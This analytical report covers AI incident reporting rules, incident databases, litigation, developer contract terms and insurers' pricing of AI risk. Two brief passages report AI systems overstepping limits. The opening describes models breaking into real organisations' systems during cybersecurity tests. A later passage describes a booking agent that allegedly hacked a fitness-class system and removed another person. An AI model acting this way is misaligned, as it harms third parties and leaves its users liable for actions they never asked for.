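The third worry is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The worry is reasonable if developers must report all unusual behaviour, but a duty to report unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would have produced four reports from Anthropic, which any agency could handle. Anthropic's searches of its own records flagged millions for review and found four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

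Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or that show a failure of safety or security. A developer could send a brief notice first, then a fuller report once it has dealt with the problem. Less urgent matters could wait for a periodic report. The law would also need to set minimum standards for testing, because developers could otherwise reduce what they have to report by testing less carefully.

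A word like "unexpected" could cause as many disputes as "deceptive" does now, which is one reason Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to refine the rules. New York's office has some of this power. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), it may consider additional reporting requirements, including information after a critical safety incident. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review, but only of which models and developers count as frontier or large. The legislature itself would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident, although a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom said the law was "designed to be updated".

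## Can losses be estimated from public records of AI incidents?

Developers report their incidents to governments in confidence, so outsiders estimating losses from AI mostly rely on court filings and databases of news stories. These sources give a fair idea of what can go wrong, but they are a poor basis for setting premiums because they contain little information on costs or how much people use AI, and they omit unreported incidents.

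### What an insurer would need to know

To estimate a deployer's expected loss, an insurer needs the number of costly failures, their average cost, and the amount of use that produced them, which insurers call exposure. Suppose, with invented figures, that retailers' chatbots handle 200 million conversations a year and make 4,000 errors that cost an average of $3,000 each. That is one costly error per 50,000 conversations. If the furniture retailer's agent handles 200,000 conversations a year, its expected loss is

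200,000 × 1/50,000 × $3,000 = $12,000.

Without the number of conversations, the insurer would know only that chatbots cost retailers $12 million in total. It couldn't work out how much more to charge for a busy chatbot than for a quiet one.

Exposure also matters when interpreting trends. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) describes a report in which the broker WTW cites a rise in AI incidents of roughly 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. But *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count can rise because people report incidents more readily, because they use AI more, or because each use causes harm more often. For most kinds of harm, public figures on use don't exist.

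### Where the incident counts come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. It draws on media reports and voluntary submissions, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for a case to be included. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that human review produces better records than automated collection, but that it is slower and the database's coverage favours English-language media and highly visible incidents.

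The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines incidents much more broadly than an insurer would define product failures. For example, Incident 1697 on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page concerns a California police officer who tracked a woman and her romantic partners with a licence-plate reader that apparently worked as intended.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages. It found 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database (AIID) has recorded for all of 2025. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. One of its records, *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), comes from a general article about the growth of deepfakes over the year, so an insurer couldn't attach a loss to it.

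A single record can also cover thousands of events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which an AI system encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 entries represented 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of these conversations must come from three entries about wider problems, one of which relies on OpenAI's statement about its users. Much of the apparent increase may therefore be due to what OpenAI chose to publish.

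Combining the databases helps only a little. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled records from the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database, AIAAIC, and used a language model to group those about the same event. The model had to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because a wrong merge would erase an incident, so some duplicates probably remain. This left 9,001 incidents. For a comparison with companies' disclosures to American investors, the study excluded 6,771 of them because no AI company or user involved files such disclosures. In many cases of misuse, nobody who had built or used the AI was named.

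### What kinds of harm the records contain

Many of the recorded incidents are crimes committed with AI. The news site Cybernews analysed 346 AIID cases from 2025 and found that 179 involved deepfakes and 132 involved fraud, according to TechRound. The financial loss is known in a few cases. A woman in Florida lost $15,000 after hearing a fake version of her daughter's voice, and a British widow lost £500,000 in a romance scam that used AI to impersonate an actor. Such cases could be useful to an insurer that covers fraud, but less so to one that covers a retailer for its chatbot's mistakes.

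Most of the 346 cases don't name a specific AI tool, so an insurer can't tell whether ten similar failures came from the same model. This makes the AIID a weak source on correlated loss.

The databases also over-represent sudden, shocking events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, suggests that this is partly why malicious use dominates the recent records and slower harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, seldom appear. Business insurers should expect the databases to under-count errors that cost many customers a little money each.

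### Why there are two totals for 2025

Stanford HAI and Cybernews both used the AIID, but Stanford counted 362 incidents for 2025 and Cybernews counted 346. The most likely reason is timing, since Voice&Data had published the lower figure by 21 January 2026 and Stanford's report came out in April. The AIID's editors keep adding older incidents, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years can change as a result. Atherton (2025), a roundup on the AIID's blog, also mentions events that "surfaced belatedly".

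Compared with the 233 incidents Stanford HAI gives for 2024, the lower total implies growth of 48% and the higher total 55%. Insurance claims can also arrive years after the event, so insurers set money aside for losses that nobody has reported yet. To do the same for AI incidents, they would need to know how late the records usually arrive.

The 16-case discrepancy is minor compared with the difference between the AIID and the OECD monitor, which won't disappear with time because the two collect different things.

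### A lawsuit is not a paid loss

Lawsuits might be a better guide to cost, since somebody thought the harm was worth suing over. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, MIT and the insurance start-up Testudo found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). But that growth started from only a few dozen suits, and the total for 2020 to 2025 was just over 700. Growth sped up from 59% in 2024 to 137% in 2025. Testudo sells insurance against such lawsuits, so it gains if companies worry about them.

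*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) counts only 173 AI lawsuits filed from 2023 to 2025, while the growth rates in the Gallagher Re report imply more than 500. The researchers started with 415 entries in George Washington University's database of AI litigation, removed four duplicates, and kept the suits that matched keywords related to generative AI and similar systems. The two teams presumably used different sources and different definitions of an AI lawsuit.

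Even a complete count of lawsuits would not show what insurers paid. Suppose ten people each sue for $5 million. Six lose, after the insurer has spent $150,000 per case on lawyers. Three settle, at $400,000 each including legal costs. The tenth sues a company whose policy excludes AI, so the insurer pays nothing. The insurer pays $2.1 million in total on demands of $50 million, and $900,000 of that goes to defending the six suits that failed.

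Reuters (2025) reported a median settlement of $4 million in AI lawsuits. Multiplying that figure by the number of suits filed would not give a reliable estimate of total losses, because plaintiffs who settle probably have stronger cases than those who give up or lose. The median also does not reflect the size of the largest payments, such as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

An insurer also cannot take the number of events from incident databases and their cost from court records, because the two sources mostly describe different harms. *Visible to the Court* (2026) found that intellectual property made up 28.79% of American federal court opinions involving AI, while the closest category made up only 0.20% of recorded incidents.

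Claims filed with insurers would be better evidence than public incident records, and some now exist. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that underwriters who insure lawyers against professional mistakes have begun to see claims involving AI, after years of concern but no claims. But each insurer normally sees only its own claims.

### Why so few deployers appear

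Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which insurance brokers' clients that use AI "barely register in the data yet". Law firms are an exception to this pattern.

Deployers may be scarce in public records because their AI products rarely cause serious harm, or because they settle problems quietly. If the furniture retailer's agent promises a 90-day return, the retailer can take back the sofa and correct the agent's instructions, and no journalist or court will hear of it. The Air Canada case became public because a passenger took a dispute over a few hundred dollars to a tribunal. Trout and colleagues note that companies have a reputational reason not to disclose AI failures, so nobody knows how often they happen. An insurer therefore shouldn't treat the shortage of deployers in public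 records as evidence of low risk.

### An attempt to set incidents against usage

Trout and colleagues wanted to find out whether AI is becoming more reliable, using a measure like road deaths per mile driven. They lacked the data to calculate a true rate, so they compared the growth of incidents with the growth of usage from 2023 to 2025.

The incident index averages four series. One counts generative AI cases in the AIID and another counts lawsuits. The other two combine figures published by OpenAI and by Anthropic, such as banned accounts, removed content and reports to a child-protection centre. The usage index averages the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models processed, and business spending on access to models, which has double weight. The series generally start at 1 in 2023, so the indices measure only growth.

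By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio between them was therefore

3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.196,

a fall of about 80% from its starting value of 1. The researchers repeated the calculation without one or two of the series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception relied only on the companies' own figures, which were incomplete for 2023.

Trout and colleagues list serious weaknesses. Three years are too few to establish a trend statistically. The incident index mixes actual harm with attempted misuse that a company stopped, and it can rise because a company gets better at detecting misuse. Most of the usage figures concern consumers, although the report is mainly about businesses. The 45 versions can't correct for these weaknesses because they all use the same data.

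The AIID is also limited by its small group of editors, who add a few dozen incidents a month. Its incident count roughly doubled while business spending on models grew 25-fold. The editors could hardly have added enough incidents to keep the ratio of incidents to spending level, so that ratio would probably have fallen even if the models had not improved. In the only comparison that uses one company's figures for both sides, OpenAI's content moderation grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation to messages fell by only about 12%.

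AI may now fail less often per use, but an insurer could still face higher claims. A deployer whose incidents and usage had both grown in line with the indices would have nearly four times as many incidents as in 2023, which a flat yearly premium would not reflect. The ratio of incidents to usage also leaves out the cost of each incident. Trout and colleagues think the worst cases are becoming more severe, and contrast an invented refund policy in 2022 with wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025.

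### How reporting bias distorts premiums

An expensive incident is more likely than a cheap one to reach a newspaper or a court. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 insured companies have 1,000 AI incidents a year. Of these, 960 cost $10,000 each and 40 cost $1 million each. Public records include 5% of the $10,000 incidents and 60% of the $1 million ones.

| | What happened | Public records |
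|---|---|---|
| Small incidents | 960 | 48 |
| Large incidents | 40 | 24 |
| All incidents | 1,000 | 72 |
| Average cost | $49,600 | $340,000 |
| Total cost | $49.6 million | $24.5 million |

An insurer that relied on the records would underestimate the frequency of incidents by a factor of about 14 and overestimate their cost by a factor of almost seven. These errors partly cancel out, but the insurer would still expect losses of $2,448 per company, about half the true figure of $4,960. With a 50% loading, it would charge $3,672 and lose nearly $1,300 on each policy before expenses.

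The size of the error depends on which part of each loss the policy covers. The deductible is the part the insured company pays itself, and the limit is the most the insurer pays.

| Policy | True expected payout per company | Estimate from public records | Estimate as share of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $4,960 | $2,448 | 49% |
| $10,000 deductible per incident | $3,960 | $2,376 | 60% |
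| $100,000 limit per incident | $1,360 | $288 | 21% |

The deductible would save the insurer $1,000 per company, but the insurer would estimate from the public records that it saves only $72. The insurer would then offer too small a discount for accepting the deductible, so most companies would choose full cover and submit hundreds of small claims that the insurer did not expect. They would also have less reason to prevent small errors. The policy with the low limit is the most underpriced, because most of its payouts are for small incidents.

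The same bias can make insurance too expensive. If the insurer learned the true number of incidents from its clients but took the average cost from public records, it would expect to pay 1,000 incidents × $340,000 = $340 million. That is $34,000 per company, almost seven times the correct amount.

An insurer that knew the reporting rates could recover the true figures of 960 small incidents and 40 large ones by dividing the 48 reported small incidents by 0.05 and the 24 reported large ones by 0.60. It could estimate the rates by checking what share of its own small and large AI claims appear in the public databases, although few insurers probably have enough claims to do this alone. Comparing the AIID with the OECD monitor would help less, because both depend heavily on the news and tend to miss the same incidents.

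## What can business buyers find out, and who carries the loss?

Before buying access to an AI model, a business can test the product and question the seller, so it can learn things that public incident records leave out. But it can't find out how often the product fails for other customers. If the product later causes a large loss, the buyer bears most of it under the standard contracts.

### What a buyer can check before signing

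The developer's published documents are the easiest place to start. Besides system cards, buyers can get many security documents. Anthropic, for example, keeps certificates, auditors' reports and compliance documents in one place for customers' security, legal and procurement teams. These documents concern data protection more than the quality of an agent's answers.

The retailer may not be free to show its insurer everything it receives. Under OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, auditors' reports are confidential, and a customer may give confidential information only to affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need it. Anthropic's commercial terms have a similar list of employees, agents and advisers. Neither list mentions insurers, so the retailer would probably have to ask permission.

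The retailer's own tests are more relevant, because they can use its returns policy and its customers' typical questions. But tests of a practical size reveal only common faults. If the agent answers 1,000 realistic questions without a costly error, the retailer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent with 200,000 conversations a year would make 600 costly errors. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 50,000, the retailer would need about 150,000 test conversations without a costly error.

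A buyer can also ask other customers, although the developer will suggest satisfied ones. OpenAI's agreement bars both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. That shouldn't prevent a private phone call, but it may discourage a customer from describing the product's failures in public.

Finally, the buyer can send the developer a questionnaire. This works best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the developer has tested the model on refund requests and what share it got wrong. A small retailer that signs up online may not get an individual reply. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) describes organisations as "buying blind".

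### What stays hidden

If ten retailers each notice one odd refund, only the developer can see a pattern, and only if the retailers report the refunds or the developer looks for them. The developer may also know of weaknesses it hasn't yet fixed, which the buyer can't allow for in its price or its checks.

Buyers also get little warning of changes. OpenAI's agreement requires it to tell customers about an update only if the update "materially reduces" the service's functionality. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that improved the model overall but made it worse at quoting a returns policy might not require any notice.

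Sometimes customers notice a problem before the developer understands it. In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. In mid-September Anthropic explained that three bugs in the systems that run the model had intermittently degraded its answers since early August. Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem, and it had found the first complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. A contract guaranteeing an unchanged version of the model would not have prevented the problem, because the bugs were outside the model itself.

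### The standard contract

Anthropic provides its service "as is" and does not promise that the model's answers are accurate, complete or free of errors. OpenAI goes slightly further and promises that its service will match its documentation "in all material respects", but this helps a buyer only if the documentation contains something measurable, such as an error rate. A wrong answer would not in itself break the contract.

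OpenAI and Anthropic both cap their liability at twelve months' fees, which Anthropic's terms describe as "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". ConductAtlas' archive page *OpenAI business terms* indicates that OpenAI kept the cap in its version dated 1 January 2026. Risk & Insurance reported that Gallagher Re found such caps to be standard among AI vendors. Both companies also generally exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits.

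The main exception is the indemnity for intellectual-property claims, to which neither developer's cap applies. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, withdraw this protection in several situations, including when the customer turned off a relevant filter, modified the output, or used it with products from elsewhere. The last condition could apply to an agent connected to a retailer's own order system.

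Suppose a deployer pays a developer $200,000 a year and faces a $5 million claim. Ignoring legal costs and the deployer's own insurance, the loss falls as follows:

| Situation | Developer pays | Deployer pays |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misleads many customers, and the developer has broken the contract | At most $200,000 | At least $4.8 million |
| The agent misleads many customers, but the developer has kept to the contract | Nothing | $5 million |
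| A publisher sues over copyright, and no exclusion applies | $5 million | Nothing |
| A publisher sues over copyright, but an exclusion applies | Probably nothing | $5 million |
| Somebody sues OpenAI over the deployer's application | Nothing, if the deployer can reimburse it | $5 million |

The last row follows from a clause in OpenAI's agreement that requires customers to cover third-party claims related to the customers' applications. The cap does not apply to this duty, so a customer that can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI may owe OpenAI $5 million. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower, covering claims about data the customer supplied and uses that break Anthropic's rules.

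The cap is even lower for new customers. A deployer whose agent causes the loss after one month may have paid only about $17,000, and faults are probably most common in the first weeks.

If the yearly chance of the $5 million claim is 1%, the deployer's share has an expected cost of at least $48,000 a year, which adds 24% to the price of the model. If the chance is 0.1%, the share adds about 2.4%. A buyer comparing two models therefore needs an estimate of this probability at least as much as the price list.

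OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a customer might recover more if it could prove that OpenAI had knowingly ignored a serious fault. Most of the proof would be in OpenAI's own records. Both developers send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so other buyers and insurers might never hear what those records contained.

The same problem is more serious in contracts for agents. OpenAI's service terms make users of its agentic features "responsible for actions they take". Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that many businesses use agents under contracts written for passive software that people controlled closely. In a case described in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), an Australian asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it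 allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Terms like OpenAI's would make the user responsible for the alleged hacking, even though he had asked only for a place in the class.

### Claims from people who signed nothing

A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, may show how far outsiders can hold the vendor liable, rather than just the deployer. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, an applicant, alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

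In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. According to Mondaq's *AI vendor liability squeeze*, no federal court had applied this theory to an AI vendor before. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed older applicants nationwide to pursue the age claim together, and they had until 7 March 2026 to join. HR Dive reported that Workday argued federal age-discrimination law does not let applicants sue over a practice merely because it disadvantages older people.

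The court has since ruled twice on Workday's attempts to have claims dismissed. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* summed up the effect of the March 2026 order as "not much, carry on". The law firm Duane Morris stressed that the June 2026 decision was not a final ruling on the merits either. So far, the case shows that an AI vendor can be sued alongside or instead of its customers, but not that it will have to pay.

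If Mobley wins, Workday could owe money to job applicants, whose claims no contract limits. AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* cites a report that applicants have received more than 1.1 billion rejections through Workday's platform, so the sums could be very large. But vendors could then demand that employers reimburse them, much as OpenAI's customers must already reimburse OpenAI for claims about their software applications.

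British lawyers disagree about how well existing law protects people harmed by AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, found that AI poses no fundamental difficulty for contract law, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). But in December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, concluded that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" to businesses and individuals harmed by AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* reports that the institute and the law firm AWO struggled to find an effective route to compensation in any of the four realistic scenarios they examined.

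Both conclusions could be right, because a court may easily interpret a contract that leaves the injured business with almost nothing. Four scenarios can't show how often businesses go uncompensated, but they suggest that a deployer shouldn't count on the general law to make up for unfavourable contract terms. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that companies are free to negotiate better terms, but that how negotiations work in practice is a different issue.

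### Why developers cap their liability

Developers can defend these caps fairly well. Anthropic's terms call the limits "an essential basis of the bargain", which implies that customers would otherwise pay more. With no cap, a 4% yearly chance of a $5 million claim would cost the developer $200,000 a year on average, the customer's entire fee. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* says that duties of care under English law will depend heavily on the facts of each case. A developer therefore can't easily predict what it would owe without a cap. One fault could also produce claims from many customers at once. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of insurance cover, which 60 claims of $5 million would exhaust.

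These arguments are weaker for faults that the developer knew about and did not disclose, because the developer could have foreseen them and a warning might have prevented the loss.

Still, a liability cap is poor evidence that a developer is hiding something. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI liability* explains that many suppliers start from their standard software contracts and add a few terms about agents. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same twelve-month formula, although their models presumably don't have the same faults.

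The promise to cover copyright claims is more informative. A developer knows what data it used for training and the buyer doesn't, yet the developer accepts this risk without a cap. Copyright losses are also hard to predict, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows. So developers will take on a risk that is uncertain and hidden from buyers, at least when they control its source and enough customers insist. They have much less control over what a deployer does with a wrong answer.

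Bargaining power probably explains part of the rest. A small retailer that signs up online can usually only accept the standard terms, while a large customer may be able to negotiate. Some large buyers may also get higher caps because they have more to lose. Pinsent Masons suggests that a customer could justify better terms where one failure might affect a whole system.

Negotiated contracts would help distinguish between these explanations, but they are normally confidential. If bargaining power matters most, large customers should get higher liability caps than small ones for the same model and the same use. If the cause is shared uncertainty, caps should rise for all customers as a model builds a record, then fall when a new model replaces it. If developers are protecting themselves against faults they know about, they should refuse to make promises mainly about tasks on which their models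 did badly in unpublished tests.

The little public evidence on change over time suggests that developers are not as uncertain as buyers. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) found that major developers' terms gave no assurance of quality, reliability or accuracy. This has changed very little, although developers have gained three more years of experience. However, they have replaced their models several times in that period, so they may never have had a long record for any one model.

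### Why so few developers offer a warranty

Grossman's argument that a warranty can reveal quality depends on the warranty costing more to the seller of a bad product. Suppose a reliable model would make two errors a year for a deployer and an unreliable one would make ten, and each error costs $3,000. A full warranty would then cost the reliable model's developer $6,000 a year and the unreliable model's developer $30,000. If buyers would pay an extra $20,000 a year for the warranty, the first developer would gain $14,000 by offering it and the second would lose $10,000. Only the first would offer it, so buyers could tell the two models apart without seeing test results.

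Moral hazard can undo this. If the deployer stops checking answers and four times as many errors reach its customers, the reliable developer has to pay $24,000 and loses $4,000. Neither developer then offers a warranty, so the buyer can't learn anything from its absence.

It is also hard to define what a warranty on a general-purpose model would cover. A developer and a retailer can agree on whether an agent quoted the right returns policy, but they might disagree about whether a marketing plan was wrong. Warranties are therefore more practical for narrow tasks. Munich Re, a reinsurer, backs performance warranties for AI developers, and CSIS mentions a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re insured after evaluating it. A Reworked article recommends that buyers negotiate an accuracy warranty for their own use, with partial cover for losses from serious errors. Partial cover would leave buyers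 with a reason to keep checking for errors.

A vendor's indemnity can be worth less than it appears, and Honigman's *AI insurance gap* examines its value when the vendor lacks enough insurance to back it. A large developer may be able to pay from its own funds, but many deployers buy agents from small companies that could not survive a single $5 million claim.

### What deployers know that developers do not

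A developer that wanted to offer better terms would face much the same problem as an insurer. The retailer knows how large a refund its agent can approve, whether staff check its answers, and how many customers have complained. The developer can measure how much the retailer uses the model, but it usually can't tell whether a wrong answer cost anybody money. Anthropic's terms require customers to answer reasonable requests for information, but only when the information supports compliance with its usage policy.

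Deployers also have reasons to keep quiet. The contracts make them responsible for checking the model's answers, so a retailer that had ignored complaints for months would weaken its own case by admitting it.

Deployers' private knowledge of how they use a model could make a higher liability cap unprofitable to sell. Suppose two deployers each pay $200,000 a year. One uses the model to write product descriptions and the other uses it to screen job applicants, with expected losses of $1,000 and $150,000 a year respectively. If the developer offers to remove the cap for an extra $50,000, only the second deployer will accept. The developer would then collect $50,000 to cover an expected loss of $150,000. To charge each deployer a suitable price, the developer would have to know what they use the model for and how carefully they check its output.

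## How do insurers price AI risk, and what have they stopped covering?

Standard contracts leave deployers with most of the loss when an AI product fails, so they have good reason to want insurance. Many of their older policies probably cover AI without mentioning it. Insurers are now getting permission to exclude AI from those policies, and a few sell separate cover for it.

### From questionnaire to premium

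An underwriter pricing the furniture retailer's customer-service agent would start with a questionnaire. Besides the usual questions about revenue and industry, Trout and colleagues recommend asking whether the agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how closely staff supervise it, and who is responsible for it. They also recommend requesting incident logs and data on how often staff overrule the agent. Few insurers seem to ask this much yet. CSIS cites the example of Beazley, whose underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance before offering cover.

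Applicants often answer such forms incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. A yearly form also misses later changes. For example, the retailer could let its agent approve much larger refunds the week after the policy starts.

The underwriter then has to estimate what a failure would cost. Insurers have few AI claims to go by, so the natural comparison is with cyber and professional liability insurance. A chatbot that copies protected text exposes its owner to much the same lawsuit as an employee who does so, and the Lloyd's Market Association suggests that relying on AI may be like relying on junior staff. The comparison with staff works fairly well for estimating the cost of one mistake. It works less well for estimating the number of mistakes, because an update to a model can change every agent built on it at once, whereas junior staff make errors individually.

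Tests can help insurers estimate how often an AI agent fails. In a performance evaluation, testers give the agent realistic tasks and count its errors. In red teaming, they try to make it fail as badly as possible, which gives an idea of the largest losses. According to Jia and colleagues, Munich Re has experts examine a model and bases the price on its error rate. Tests can also reveal differences between products that look alike on an insurance application. Trout and colleagues cite an attempt to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar ability and age. Results varied dramatically between companies, apparently because their safeguards differed.

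Trout and colleagues propose combining these estimates in a formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the chance of one per use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next two factors adjust for the product's design and the industry it is used in. The accumulation factor raises the premium to cover the chance that many clients will have failures at the same time.

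On the invented figures used earlier, the retailer's agent makes one costly error per 50,000 conversations and has an expected loss of $12,000 a year. Suppose the underwriter takes off 20% because staff approve large refunds and 10% because selling furniture is less risky than giving financial advice, then adds 25% for accumulation. With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is

$12,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.25 / 0.9 = $12,000.

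The formula leaves out the insurer's expenses. If selling the policy and handling claims take another 30% of the premium, the divisor falls to 0.6 and the premium rises to $18,000. The discounts in this example are realistic. Cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after safety inspections.

The probability is much harder to estimate. If the agent made one costly error per 5,000 conversations, the premium should be $180,000. But that agent would complete a 1,000-conversation test without a costly error 82% of the time, compared with 98% for the better agent. An error-free test of that size therefore hardly helps the underwriter choose between premiums of $18,000 and $180,000.

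The insurer can protect itself from such a mistake by capping what it pays. Many insurers set a sublimit, which is a lower limit for AI losses within a larger policy. Jia and colleagues also describe experiments with parametric cover, which pays a fixed amount when a specified failure occurs, so nobody has to argue about the size of the loss.

### What Lloyd's underwriters believe about their clients

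The Lloyd's Market Association's 2025 survey covered 65 scenarios in which AI might lead to a claim. Underwriters gave 94% of the 144 responses. Only four scenarios drew enough responses to analyse, and none of those drew more than 19.

| Scenario | Plausibility (out of 5) | Size of loss (out of 5) | Overall impact (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
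| An AI malfunction stops a firm's computer systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| A firm recalls a product that AI designed or made | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

The association concluded that underwriters were only modestly concerned, although 86% of responses predicted that clients would use more AI within two to three years. The results for individual scenarios are uncertain because they are based on few responses. For instance, 58% of those who considered the scenario of wrong professional advice thought a loss might reach the full policy limit, but that is at most 11 people.

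Underwriters also mostly trusted their clients' precautions. In 45% of responses across all scenarios, they rated the precautions as adequate in most cases, in another 37% as adequate to prevent a severe loss, and in 18% as inadequate. For professional advice, 89% thought the precautions were adequate, yet 33% did not know whether clients tested their AI properly. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them rated the precautions as adequate without knowing whether clients tested their AI properly.

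Trout and colleagues contrast this confidence with a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys don't quite conflict, because a firm can use a simple chatbot safely without mature rules for autonomous agents. The association itself explains that most answers rest on opinion rather than data, which is a better reason to doubt them.

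Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that, in research by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. David Powell, head of technical underwriting at the Lloyd's Market Association, sees "early indicators" of future claims, according to the association's *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026).

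### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI and concluded that it violates three of them under traditional insurance models. They found some or minimal challenges in meeting the other six.

| Criterion | Jia and colleagues' concern about generative AI | Violated? |
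|---|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Without systematic validation, nobody can easily tell whether failures are random | No |
| The maximum possible loss is manageable | Faulty code could disrupt services on a massive scale | Yes |
| The average loss is moderate | Incidents can bring high financial and reputational costs | Yes |
| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | Data is limited, but there should be enough losses in the medium term | No |
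| Information asymmetry is not excessive | Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how firms manage them | Yes |
| Premiums are adequate and affordable | A loading for uncertainty may be too much for smaller firms | No |
| Coverage limits are acceptable | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms | No |
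| The law permits the cover | Changing laws make it hard to define what is insurable | No |

CSIS is inconsistent about which criteria AI fails. Its main findings list loss frequency, but its detailed discussion lists average loss instead. Jia and colleagues confirm in their own summary that AI fails on maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry.

Jia and colleagues call the assessment "inherently subjective", and the conclusion about average loss is open to question. CSIS supports that conclusion with cases in which false AI content cost from C$812 (Air Canada) to $1.5 billion (Anthropic's copyright settlement). But that settlement concerned how a developer got its training data, which has little to do with what an insurer might pay for a retailer's chatbot. An insurer that prices one kind of deployer at a time faces a much narrower range of losses.

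A limit also partly solves the problem of the maximum loss, because an insurer that covers the retailer for up to $1 million can't lose more than that on the policy, however badly the agent behaves. But it can still lose $1 million on every other policy at the same time, so the main difficulty is correlated loss.

### Do riskier firms want more insurance?

Jia and colleagues took the higher demand among firms with severe past failures as a hint of adverse selection, but their survey is a weak test of that. It measured demand by what firms said they would pay and by whether they believed their current insurance covered generative AI. A firm may believe this simply because it has not read its policy closely. The survey also did not compare the cover that firms bought with their later claims.

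An insurer can also ask about past failures on the application form and charge more for them, in which case they create no adverse selection unless the applicant lies. A failure may change a firm's fears more than its risk. People often buy flood insurance just after a flood, although the next one may be no more likely than before. A firm may even become safer after a bad failure by fixing the cause.

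Jia and colleagues also found that frequent minor failures don't necessarily increase demand for insurance. If firms bought insurance because they privately knew their AI was unreliable, frequent failures should increase demand too, though firms may not want to insure small losses. The survey is therefore compatible with adverse selection but provides little evidence for it.

### Models that insurers cannot examine

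Gallagher Re worries that underwriters can't price the risk of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which only vetted partners could use at first. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) describes these restricted models as a new category alongside open-source, open-weight and proprietary models. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published findings, but Reinsurance News reports that Gallagher Re still says insurers need wider access to see how it performs in different uses.

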